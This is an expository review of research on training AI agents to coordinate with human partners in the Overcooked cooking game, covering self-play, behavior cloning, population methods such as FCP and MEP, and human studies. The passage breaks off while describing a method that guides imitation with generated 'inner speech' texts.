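# Training coordination agents from human gameplay data and models of biased human behavior

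## The cooking task and the problem of an unfamiliar human partner

Human-AI coordination is the study of programs that share a task with a person, where both act at the same time and receive the same reward. Much of the research has a harder goal, called zero-shot coordination, in which the program must play well with a person it has never met, without practice games or prior agreement. The standard way to train a game-playing program is to have it play with copies of itself, but this works badly for coordinating with unfamiliar people. Since 2019, some researchers have tried to fix this by adding recordings of real human games or assumptions about how people behave to the training.

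Most of this work uses Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that study zero-shot coordination in the game.

### The kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked as a test of coordination. Two chefs share a grid, and at every time step each picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is holding and facing. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 time steps of cooking. A chef must then fetch a dish, put the soup in it and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. A test game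 lasts 400 time steps, or about a minute. A score of 200 means the team delivered ten soups.

Many papers use the same five kitchens. Cramped Room is one small room where the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef has a separate room. The left room is close to the serving counter but has its ingredients far from the pots, while the right room has its ingredients close to the pots but is far from the serving counter. The sensible split is for the right-hand chef to fill pots and the left-hand chef to serve. Coordination Ring is a loop where the chefs block each other unless they both go in the same direction. Forced Coordination divides the equipment so that one chef can only hand over onions and dishes and the other can only cook and serve, so neither can make a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a loop around a central counter. A chef can do the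 whole job by walking around it, but passing onions across the counter is faster, though less obvious.

### What self-play learns

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here it is usually a neural network that takes in the state of the kitchen and outputs six probabilities, one for each action. The two common ways to train one are behavior cloning and reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning is supervised learning on recorded human games, in which the network learns to predict the player's next action from the state. Reinforcement learning needs no recordings and adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected score. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), plays a batch of games, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much one update can change the policy. To speed up training, Carroll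 and colleagues also gave small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero.

Self-play trains an agent by reinforcement learning with copies of the agent in both roles. A best response to a given partner is the policy that earns the highest expected team score with that partner. If self-play succeeds, the agent becomes a best response to itself, but the training objective does not include performing well with any other partner.

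Conventions cause the trouble. These are arbitrary habits of coordination that work only if both players share them. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives a very simple example. Two agents start on opposite sides of an empty grid and earn a reward when they occupy different goal squares. Red can go up and blue down, or the reverse. Each self-play run settles on one of these conventions, so when a red agent is paired with a blue agent from a run that settled on the other, both head for the same square.

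Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen layout used only the top pot, while people use both. The agent therefore stood waiting for a soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents usually relied on a single direction of travel for each part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

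### Why the same mistake is harmless in chess and costly in a kitchen

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, even though those experts were unfamiliar opponents. Something about sharing a reward must therefore make unfamiliar humans a problem. Carroll and colleagues explain it with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, then the human does the same, and the agent plans as if the human will reply perfectly.

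One tree is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. The agent goes right, where a perfect opponent would limit it to 3, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because a correct reply from the human would give both players 8, the best outcome. The human errs again, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

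To see why in general, let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human replies $b$. The competitive planner picks the $a$ with the highest $\min_b u(a,b)$. This value is a lower bound on its payoff, because any other reply gives the agent at least as much. The cooperative planner picks the $a$ with the highest $\max_b u(a,b)$, which is an upper bound and guarantees no minimum payoff. Planning for the worst case doesn't solve the problem in a shared task. In Forced Coordination, the worst partner stands still, so every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

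Jha and colleagues also note that self-play in a zero-sum game keeps producing new situations, because each improvement on one side rewards the other for finding a counter. In a cooperative game with several good solutions, they say, training instead settles on one of them, because neither player gains by trying a different one alone.

### How much of the failure is really convention

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten PPO agents per kitchen, identical except for the random seed, and compared how each scored with itself (self-play) and with the other nine (cross-play). They then repeated the training with varied starting positions. To get these, they let different agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play games from the saved states. Different agents never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on a convention.

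| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores in Counter Circuit more than doubled, and in Forced Coordination the gap nearly disappeared. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail mostly because they stall in states they have never seen, and that clashing conventions matter less. This explanation fits their table well except for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remains and there are two incompatible ways to walk.

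Cross-play with sibling agents is also an easy test to pass. Carroll and colleagues saw agents waiting at the wrong pot in Asymmetric Advantages, yet that kitchen shows no cross-play gap, presumably because agents from the same training share the habit. Even in Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues found that a person who leaves plates on several counters can bring publicly available trained agents to a halt.

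The result matters for any claim that human data helps. A cloned human is an erratic partner, so an agent that trains with one encounters more situations in the kitchen than an agent that trains with itself. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety explained their own findings and thought it unlikely, but it looks more likely now. A fair test of a method that uses recorded people would therefore compare it with a method that gets variety from another source.

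### The objective, and a pool of simulated partners

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write the goal down in a form that covers nearly everything in this field. Let $\pi_A$ be the policy of the coordination agent, the one in training, and $\pi_H$ the policy of a human partner. Their expected score together is

$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^{A},a_t^{H})\Big],$$

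where $R$ is the shared reward for the state and the two actions at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes earlier soups count a little more. The coordination agent should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_H}\big[J(\pi_A,\pi_H)\big].$$

$P_H$ is the distribution of human policies, or how common each way of playing is among the people the agent might meet. Nobody knows $P_H$, so every method replaces it with some $\hat P_H$ that a computer can sample from. Self-play is the crudest replacement, since it puts all the probability on the agent's own policy.

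A better method, still without human data, first builds a pool of partners by self-play, then freezes the pool and trains a single agent with it. The best-known version is fictitious co-play (FCP), introduced by Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. FCP trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed, which is meant to lead them to different conventions. It keeps three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent. This gives 96 partners with a range of skill, and the weaker ones need no extra training. In the second stage, each game draws a partner at random and only the coordination agent learns, so it has to adapt to the partner. It also needs memory, because it can find out which partner it has only by watching that partner play.

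The weak partners mattered most. Strouse and colleagues tested FCP with a human proxy, a policy cloned from held-out human games and used only for evaluation. Their version of the game cooks tomatoes and these test games run for 540 steps, so the results, in soups per game, are not comparable with the scores above. The full method delivered 10.6 soups with the proxy, and removing the earlier checkpoints cut this to 4.7. With an untrained partner, the same change cut the score from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of seeds had a milder effect, with 4 seeds giving 8.4 soups, 32 giving 10.6 and 128 giving 10.8. Twelve partners of mixed skill (8.4 soups) were therefore far better for training than thirty-two experts (4.7). People in the same study stood still for most time steps, which an expert self-play partner hardly ever does, and FCP outscored an agent trained against a human clone in games with real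 people.

Random seeds are a haphazard source of variety, though. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward it directly. Their method, MEP, begins from a natural measure of diversity: how unpredictable each agent in the pool is (its entropy), plus how far apart each pair of agents is (their KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The pairwise part grows with the square of the pool size and has no upper limit, which can upset training. So they use the entropy of the pool's average policy $\bar\pi$ instead, which is bounded, cheap to compute, and provably never larger than the original measure. In practice every agent in the pool trains on the reward

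$$R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

An action that the pool as a whole takes 1% of the time earns a bonus of about 4.6α, while one it takes half the time earns about 0.7α. Agents therefore come to favor actions that the others rarely take.

Setting the weight α too high can reward random actions, because they also count as diversity. In Counter Circuit, the pool's entropy rose from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 at α = 0.04. The maximum for six actions is ln 6, or 1.792, so the pool was almost certainly acting nearly at random. Zhao and colleagues mostly used α = 0.01.

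MEP also changes the second stage. It selects partners with whom the agent scores badly more often, with a probability proportional to the cube of their difficulty rank. With five agents and three checkpoints each, the hardest of the fifteen partners appears in roughly 23% of games. This is meant to raise the agent's worst-case score rather than its average, and Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee for it. If a human's action probabilities are everywhere within a fraction ε of some pool member's, then the agent's score with that human is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ times the worst score in the pool, for a game of $T$ steps. The guarantee is weak, because even at ε = 0.01 the factor is only about 0.018 for a game of 400 steps.

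Zhao and colleagues report that MEP with five agents beat FCP with ten in all five kitchens when the partner was a human proxy. Yu and colleagues later reran both methods with equal pools of 36. The two tied in Coordination Ring at about 161 points, and MEP scored higher in Counter Circuit, 109 to 96. The best earlier published score in Counter Circuit was about 55, so careful re-implementation raised the score more than choosing MEP over FCP did.

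Zhang and colleagues still use this method, with its seeds and three levels of checkpoint, but they train both the partners and the final agent across many randomly generated kitchens.

### What the pool leaves out

Every agent in an FCP or MEP pool learned by making soup for points with a copy of itself, so the pools leave out some ways a partner might behave. *PopGen* (2026) reports tests with scripted partners who do only part of the job. When the partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot over 50 games. It had learned to plate, which the partner was already doing, so nobody made the soup. FCP and MEP agents also fixated on plating and did little when the partner had taken that job. The shortfall with real people persists in recent work. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 participants played one-minute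 games, and human-AI teams generally scored below AI-AI teams, which the study attributes to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

Methods that account for human behavior differ mostly in what they substitute for $P_H$. The simplest substitute is a single policy cloned from recorded games, though a small set of recordings can also yield several clones or more varied ones. Another approach trains the coordination agent with a copy of itself and keeps the agent close to an anchor policy, usually a clone, so that the copy also stays close to human play. Other methods start from a theory of how people fall short. People may choose better actions more often than worse ones without always choosing the best, or they may pursue a hidden reward that the game does not score. Finally, a generative model trained on many games can produce new partners, each from a short vector of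 numbers.

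## Training against an imitation of recorded players

The most direct substitute for $P_H$ is a single model that imitates the people in some recorded games. Carroll and colleagues tried this in the paper that introduced the cooking game. They expected agents trained with other agents to do much worse with people than with each other, and human data to recover a good part of that loss.

### Eight games per kitchen

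Pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played the five kitchens together in a browser. Each recorded game ran for about 1,200 time steps, three times as long as a test game. Carroll and colleagues discarded games that stopped early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. A person alone scores nothing in Forced Coordination, so the cutoff for that kitchen must have been a looser judgment.

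| Kitchen | Lowest score kept | Games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

Carroll and colleagues then split each kitchen's games at random into two halves. They used one half to train the clone that serves as the partner model and the other to train the human proxy, which they kept for testing. Each partner model therefore learned from about eight games (six in Forced Coordination), or some 24 minutes of play. Each joint trajectory counts twice, once for predicting the first player's actions and once for predicting the second player's, so a clone has around 18,000 examples. They set aside 15% of these to check the predictions.

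Behavior cloning adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat\pi_H(a_i\mid s_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the action the person took in state $s_i$ and $\hat\pi_H$ is the clone. A perfect prediction every time gives zero, and guessing evenly among the six actions gives ln 6, or about 1.79.

With so little data, the choice of input matters a lot. The reinforcement learning agents receive a complete map of the kitchen as 20 grids, each marking one kind of thing. The clone receives 64 hand-designed numbers. Most give the relative positions of the other player and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving counter and pot, with a separate entry for a pot in each stage of filling and cooking. The rest give the player's own position, the direction it faces and whether it stands next to an empty counter. A rule such as "walk toward the nearest pot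 that needs an onion" is easy to express in these terms, and it carries over to positions where no recorded player stood. The clone's network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

Carroll and colleagues first compared cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its play from the recordings. Cloning worked better in these early trials, but clones sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other. A hard-coded rule therefore makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position.

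They trained five clones and five proxies per kitchen and picked one of each by hand, preferring a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone because they reasoned that a real person would probably play a little better than an imitation. Most clones, when paired with a copy of themselves, scored about as well as an average human in the first three kitchens and clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

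### The partner as part of the kitchen

The next step places the clone inside the environment. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that the kitchen goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ and its partner takes action $b$. If the clone always chooses $b$, the agent faces

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \hat\pi_H(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The partner no longer appears on the left-hand side because its behavior is now part of the agent's environment, like the cooking timer. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem that PPO can solve, and the solution is a best response to the clone. Unlike in self-play, the partner never changes, so only the agent can adapt.

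This works because the clone's next action depends only on the current state, apart from the rule for getting unstuck. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which a partner may react to earlier events or be one of several types. The agent then sees only part of the relevant state. To infer the rest, it needs a memory, which the 2019 agents did not have.

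In most kitchens, an agent trained with the clone from the start never learned to play well, because a competent clone can make soup unaided and the agent left it to earn the points. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with pure self-play and gradually replaced it with training with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 time steps. The share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million steps, after which the clone was the only partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the shift began at 1 million steps and ended at 7 million. Forced Coordination didn't need a gradual shift, because a clone can't score there without help.

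### Results with the human proxy

In simulation, Carroll and colleagues paired the human proxy with each of four agents: a self-play agent, an agent from population-based training, the clone itself, and the agent trained with the clone. In the population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and copies of the best one, with slightly altered training settings, periodically replaced the worst. Carroll and colleagues averaged the results of 100 games for each agent and repeated the training with five random seeds.

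They also trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, so that it practiced with the exact partner it would meet in the test. It scored less than two self-play agents do together because the proxy is a weaker player, and no training method can avoid that drop. If an agent scores below the gold standard, the further drop comes from having prepared for the wrong partner.

That further drop was large for the self-play and population-trained agents. When paired with the proxy, they struggled even to match the plain clone, which did nothing to compensate for mistakes. The clone-trained agent did better than all of them and came closer to the gold standard.

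The test favors the clone-trained agent, though. The clone and the proxy learned from the same pool of players, and they use the same 64 features, the same small network architecture, and the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues say the clone is very probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. The simulation does show that training with a roughly correct model of the partner beats training with a badly wrong one, but it doesn't show whether eight games are enough to get a roughly correct model of a person.

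An experiment with planning algorithms, feasible in only two kitchens, shows how much a planner can depend on an accurate model of its partner. The first planner computed the best joint plan for both chefs, took one step of its own part, observed what the partner did, and planned again. It did extremely well with a copy of itself and far worse with the proxy, apparently because its plans assumed perfectly efficient movement and the proxy was much slower. A second planner searched for the best plan given a model of the partner. It did well with the proxy when it used the proxy as its model, but often scored little or nothing when it used the clone instead.

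The second planner failed by getting stuck in loops. To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues had each model always take its most probable action, which removed all randomness. If neither player has memory or randomness, a pair that returns to an earlier state repeats the same few moves until time runs out. So a small error in the model made the planner fail almost completely. This is partly an artifact of removing the randomness, and the PPO agents, which trained with a randomized clone, suffered less from it. Still, the planning results support using a human model only when it is exact.

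### The study with sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the clone-trained agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two seats in Asymmetric Advantages, it and its human partners also outscored pairs of humans, which an agent that only imitated people would be unlikely to do.

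An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the three groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49. If the groups did not truly differ, a value at least that high would occur in about two of every thousand experiments. In follow-up comparisons, the advantage over self-play had a p-value of .01, and the advantage over population-based training had a p-value below .01.

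The result is less solid than these figures suggest. The 224 degrees of freedom show that the test treated each game as a separate observation, although each person played up to five and only about 20 people met each agent. Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games, about one in seven. In some of these the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find its weaknesses. The removals were spread fairly evenly over the three agents. With all games included, the statistic falls to F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives p ≈ .02 (the paper prints p < .01), and the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). One conference reviewer pointed out that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. Another worried that a fixed order of kitchens lets people improve as they play. That makes the kitchens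 hard to compare with one another, but it shouldn't favor any agent, because all three groups had the same order.

The agents' behavior in the kitchen is in some ways more informative than their total scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agent waited at the top pot, the clone-trained agent used whichever pot the situation called for. In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent took the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go around in the direction the person had chosen.

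The clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even if its partner stood in the corner it needed to pass through. A person soon notices this and keeps out of that corner, but the proxy never does. Human adaptation therefore reduces some of the problems that rigid agents cause, and the clone-trained agent causes fewer of them to begin with.

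Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each agent predicted what the people in the study would do next. Both clones predicted fairly well, while the self-play and population-trained agents did poorly. To keep the loss finite, they treated every model as assigning a probability of at least 0.001 to the action the person took. This mostly helped the self-play agents' scores, because those agents often put almost all their probability on the wrong action.

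### Where a cloned partner falls short

Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the clone, which played badly in those layouts and so left the agent trained with it poorly prepared for a competent partner. Forced Coordination also had the fewest recordings, and Counter Circuit depends on passing onions over the counter at the right time, which is probably harder to learn from a few games than walking to a pot.

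Better clones would still leave a problem that comes from the optimization itself. A clone is reliable only in situations similar to those in its recordings. Suppose it makes an unhuman choice in 1% of time steps. Over a 400-step game, the chance of at least one such choice is $1-0.99^{400}$, or about 98%, and each one may lead to a state that no recorded player reached, where the next choice is even less dependable. Reinforcement learning makes matters worse, because it searches for whatever earns points with the clone. The score it maximizes is

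$$J(\pi_A,\hat\pi_H)=J(\pi_A,\pi_H)+e(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_H$ is a real player and $e(\pi_A)$ is the amount by which the clone flatters the agent's policy. Of two policies that do equally well with real people, training will prefer the one with the larger error. If the clone happened to step aside every time the agent stood in some odd corner, PPO could build a whole routine on that, and the routine would fail with the first person who stayed put.

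Carroll and colleagues expected this kind of exploitation. They proposed collecting new games between people and the current agent, retraining the clone on them, and repeating. This provides human data for the situations the agent's behavior leads to, but every round needs more players. Later methods keep the agent's play close to human play, which leaves less room for routines that exploit the clone.

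Another fault comes from training a single clone on many people's games. If a share $w_k$ of the examples comes from players with policy $\pi_k$, the clone minimizes its loss by learning the mixture $\sum_k w_k\pi_k(a\mid s)$. If half the recorded players always fill the top pot and half always fill the bottom one, a clone without memory picks a pot at random on every trip. Over five trips, each real player goes to the same pot every time, but the clone does so in only one run out of 16. An agent trained with this clone gains nothing by noticing its partner's habits, because the clone has none. Knott and colleagues considered training one clone for each recorded person but found that no one had played enough games.

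The clone also can't adapt to the agent. A real person who notices that the agent always delivers by the right-hand side will plan around it, and a good teammate could take advantage of that, for instance by being predictable. Training with an unchanging partner never rewards the agent for behaving in ways a person could easily learn.

### Human play or just noise?

The main objection to crediting human data for these results is that an erratic clone may help by exposing the agent to more states, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. The first is that population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet its agents failed in the same way as self-play agents. This is weak evidence, because the population had only three members, which trained together and could settle on shared conventions. The second reason is stronger. Unfamiliar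 states don't hamper a planner, since it makes a new plan from whatever state it is in, yet the first planner still did badly with the proxy. Its trouble can only have come from wrong assumptions about its partner. This shows the value of knowing the partner, but the planner that relied on the clone for that knowledge got stuck.

The Asymmetric Advantages layout gives some reason to train with human data. To learn to use both pots, an agent must often see a partner fill the second one, and a partner that acts at random will rarely bring three onions to the same pot. A clone fills the pot because people do, so some of the variety it adds is purposeful and would be slow to get from random actions.

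However, the clone doesn't supply nearly enough variety. The clone-trained agent was among those that Gessler and colleagues brought to a halt by leaving plates on counters. Knott and colleagues examined such failures with hand-designed tests, each with an obvious right answer. For example, the agent should take over the work of a partner who stops moving, and step aside for one who needs to get past with a soup. No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests about unusual states and 95% of those about unusual partners.

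Knott and colleagues also tried starting each training game from a state taken from recorded human games. Agents that trained this way with a clone as partner passed more of the tests, but their average score with 20 held-out simulated partners stayed about the same. The extra states may not matter for ordinary play, or the clone may already have been providing the states that do. Training with several clones, which differed only in their random seeds, improved both measures.

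In 2019, Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. To test this, they suggested training one self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens, so that it would have to learn general habits of coordination. Jha and colleagues ran a very similar experiment in 2025. They trained a single self-play agent for 3 billion time steps on kitchens from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different solvable ones. They excluded the five standard kitchens from training, then tested the agent with 80 people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring.

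This agent outscored FCP when playing with people, even though FCP had trained in the test kitchens and this agent had not. People also found it the least frustrating partner and the best at adapting to them, and it bumped into them less often than the other agents did. It used no human data, so variety in kitchens can evidently replace much of the variety in partners.

E3T, short for "efficient end-to-end training", scored higher still in the same study, and it comes close to a direct test of the objection. Its partner is a copy of the agent with noise added. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives the formula as

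$$\pi_p=\epsilon\,\pi_r+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_e,$$

where $\pi_e$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi_r$ is a random one and $\epsilon$ is the share of random actions. Noise isn't the only ingredient, because E3T also trains a network to predict the partner's next action from its recent moves, and the agent uses that prediction when it acts. Even so, a method with no recordings and a deliberately erratic partner had the best scores with real people.

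In the study by Strouse and colleagues, FCP, too, had already beaten a clone-trained agent when paired with people. These results make the noise explanation much more plausible than it looked in 2019, although Jha and colleagues didn't include a clone-trained agent in their comparison. Settling the matter would require training two otherwise identical agents, one with a clone and one with an equally erratic partner that doesn't resemble a person. One reviewer thanked Carroll and colleagues for an extra experiment roughly like this, which compared their method with a partner that plays optimally apart from random errors, but the published paper doesn't list such a partner among its conditions.

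## Getting more from a small set of recorded games

A clone trained on eight games plays badly in the harder kitchens, has quirks that reinforcement learning can exploit, blends many players into one and doesn't adapt to its partner. More recordings would help with some of these faults, but every game takes two people's time. Several researchers have instead tried to get more out of the recordings they had, usually a few dozen games in Overcooked.

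### Starting from a competent player

A new neural network has random weights and gives roughly equal probability to all six actions. If it is trained only by cloning, it has to learn everything about the kitchen from the recordings, including that onions belong in pots. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) avoid using human data for this. They first train a self-play agent for about 600 million time steps on kitchens from a generator that can produce around $10^{13}$ of them. They then copy the agent's weights into the human model, which has the same architecture, and clone the recorded games as usual.

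The starting weights matter because cloning on a small dataset doesn't move them very far. Training changes the weights in small steps and stops once predictions on held-out games get worse. Stopping early has roughly the same effect as minimizing

$$L(\theta)+\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the cloning loss, $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $c$ is a number that is larger the sooner training stops. In Bayesian statistics, the second term corresponds to a prior, an assumption made before looking at the data, that the right weights lie near $\theta_0$. A random $\theta_0$ therefore amounts to assuming that people press buttons at random, while self-play weights amount to assuming that they play almost perfectly. Where the recordings give little guidance, the model falls back on whichever assumption it started with. Both are wrong about people, but Yang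 and colleagues argue that the second is much closer to the truth, so correcting it should take less data.

Another version freezes every layer of the network except the last. The network keeps the internal description of the kitchen it learned in self-play, and training on the human games adjusts only the roughly 390 weights that turn this description into action probabilities.

This study used a simulated player instead of people. The player picks its next task greedily, plans a path to it, and has a 50% chance of doing nothing at each time step, because human players wait in about half of all time steps. Two copies of this player played one game in each of 40 kitchens, for a total of about 40 minutes of play. The models receive the full map of the kitchen (910 numbers) instead of the 64 hand-designed features that the 2019 clones used, since it would be hard to design features that suit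 every kitchen. Yang and colleagues tested the models in five other kitchens, from very easy to very hard.

| Start of the human model | Prediction loss | Play when paired with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.60 | No soup delivered in any kitchen |
| Self-play weights | 1.70 | Much closer to the simulated player's score |
| Self-play weights, all but last layer frozen | 1.61 | Similar, and better in the harder kitchens |

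Prediction loss alone is a poor way to choose a partner model. By that measure, the self-play start seems useless or slightly harmful, but the clone with the random start reached its low loss mostly by giving too much probability to waiting. A model that ignored the kitchen and always gave 50% to waiting and 10% to each other action would beat all three, with a loss of about 1.50. Such a model predicts a slow player fairly well, but it would be a hopeless stand-in for one because it mostly waits.

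Yang and colleagues next trained a coordination agent with each human model and tested the agents with the simulated player. All the agents started from self-play weights, so they differed only in their training partners. The agents whose partner models also started from self-play scored highest in almost all of the five kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. In most of the kitchens, they also matched or beat agents trained in the test kitchen with recordings from it. Training with a bad enough human model was worse than training with none, since the agent trained with the random-start clone did worse than plain self-play.

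The simulation probably makes the method look better than it is. The method's central assumption is that people are closer to optimal than to random, and the simulated player fits this well because it is a sensible planner with pauses added. Yang and colleagues reply that this player scores far below an optimal one. But its low score comes from the pauses, and its choice of tasks is still reasonable. A real person who never thinks of passing onions over the counter departs from optimal play in a different way. Two other simulated players, with errors in their movements and choice of tasks, gave similar results in early trials, which reduces this concern a little. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) later reused the five kitchens and the simulated player and added a test with real people. But its method uses no human data and was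 compared with other ways of choosing training kitchens, so the value of the self-play start with real partners is still unknown.

Chess programs that imitate particular people use a similar approach with real players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from a general model of human players, improves it using prototype players with long game histories, and then adapts it to one new person. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), this takes around 2,500 games from each prototype player but as few as 20 from the new one. The method still needs a lot of human data, but most of it comes from other people. Overcooked has no comparable archive of games, which makes a model trained through self-play an attractive starting point.

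Starting from self-play mainly makes the clone more competent, including in kitchens with no recorded games. The result is still a single model that averages over all the recorded players, and PPO can still exploit its errors.

### Several models of the same players

A cheap defense against exploitation is to train several clones on the same recordings and draw one at random for each training game. If clone $k$ flatters the agent's policy by $e_k(\pi_A)$, training with $K$ clones maximizes

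$$J(\pi_A,\pi_H)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k(\pi_A).$$

A quirk found in one clone out of 20 is now useful in only 5% of games, so a routine built on it is rarely worth learning. Averaging across the clones doesn't remove errors they all make in situations the recordings rarely cover.

Knott and colleagues found that their agents improved when they trained with 20 clones per kitchen instead of one. They had 28 to 31 usable games in each of four new kitchens and set aside about half of them to build test partners. The single clone was the best player of the 20, so the agents improved even though their training partners were worse on average.

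They also tried to improve the human model itself. Their Theory of Mind model, named after the ability to reason about what others are thinking, is a hand-written planner. At every step it lists the tasks to do, picks one and chooses a move toward it. Ten adjustable numbers control its strategy, such as how many tasks it looks ahead and whether it considers what its partner seems to be doing, and its movement, such as how often it pauses and whether it gives way after a collision. Fitting ten numbers takes far less data than training a network, and the planner acts sensibly even in states that no recorded player reached.

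By the hand-designed tests, this was a large improvement over cloning. These are the shares of tests that the partner models themselves passed:

| Type of test | Clone | Theory of Mind model |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | 21% | 81% |
| Unusual partners | 45% | 74% |
| Unusual partners that only memory can identify | 29% | 53% |

Agents trained with the planner were nevertheless no better overall, and often worse. An agent trained with a single planner coped better with unusual states than one trained with a single clone, but this advantage vanished once training games began from states in the human recordings. Using twenty planners with hand-picked settings instead of one usually either didn't help or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that such different partners made learning too hard for the agent. That explanation fits poorly with their findings that planners with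 randomly chosen settings made better partners than the hand-picked ones, and that results improved slowly as the pool grew to 500.

A pool of ten clones and ten planners gave the best scores with held-out partners. However, the held-out partners were also ten clones and ten planners, and the mixed pool's advantage over a pool of clones came entirely from one kitchen, which has a corridor that only one chef can pass at a time. The safer conclusion is that extra clones help and require no extra recordings, while a partner model that copes well with odd situations isn't necessarily a good one to train with. Strouse and colleagues similarly found that half-trained partners were the most useful in FCP's pool.

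Extra clones don't restore the differences between people, because every clone learns from the same mixture of players. Each of the 20 clones still chooses a pot at random on every trip.

### Imitation guided by a description of the player's intent

To reproduce a habit, a clone needs something that stays the same from one trip to the next. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, supply this with a short text about what the player is trying to do. They call the text inner speech, after a psychological theory that people guide their actions by talking to themselves. In their method, MIMIC, the clone's action probabilities become

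$$p(a\mid s)=\int p(a\mid s,m)\,p(m\mid s)\,dm,$$

where $m$ is the inner speech in numerical form. Two players in the same state can then act differently because they have a different $m$.

The recorded players didn't say what they were thinking, so GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and language, writes the texts. Trivedi and colleagues turn each recorded game into a short animation, show GPT-4o eight at a time, and ask it to write the player's thoughts in each game in a way that distinguishes it from the other seven. Generating texts for more than 400 recordings cost about two dollars. Another network, CLIP, converts each text into a vector.

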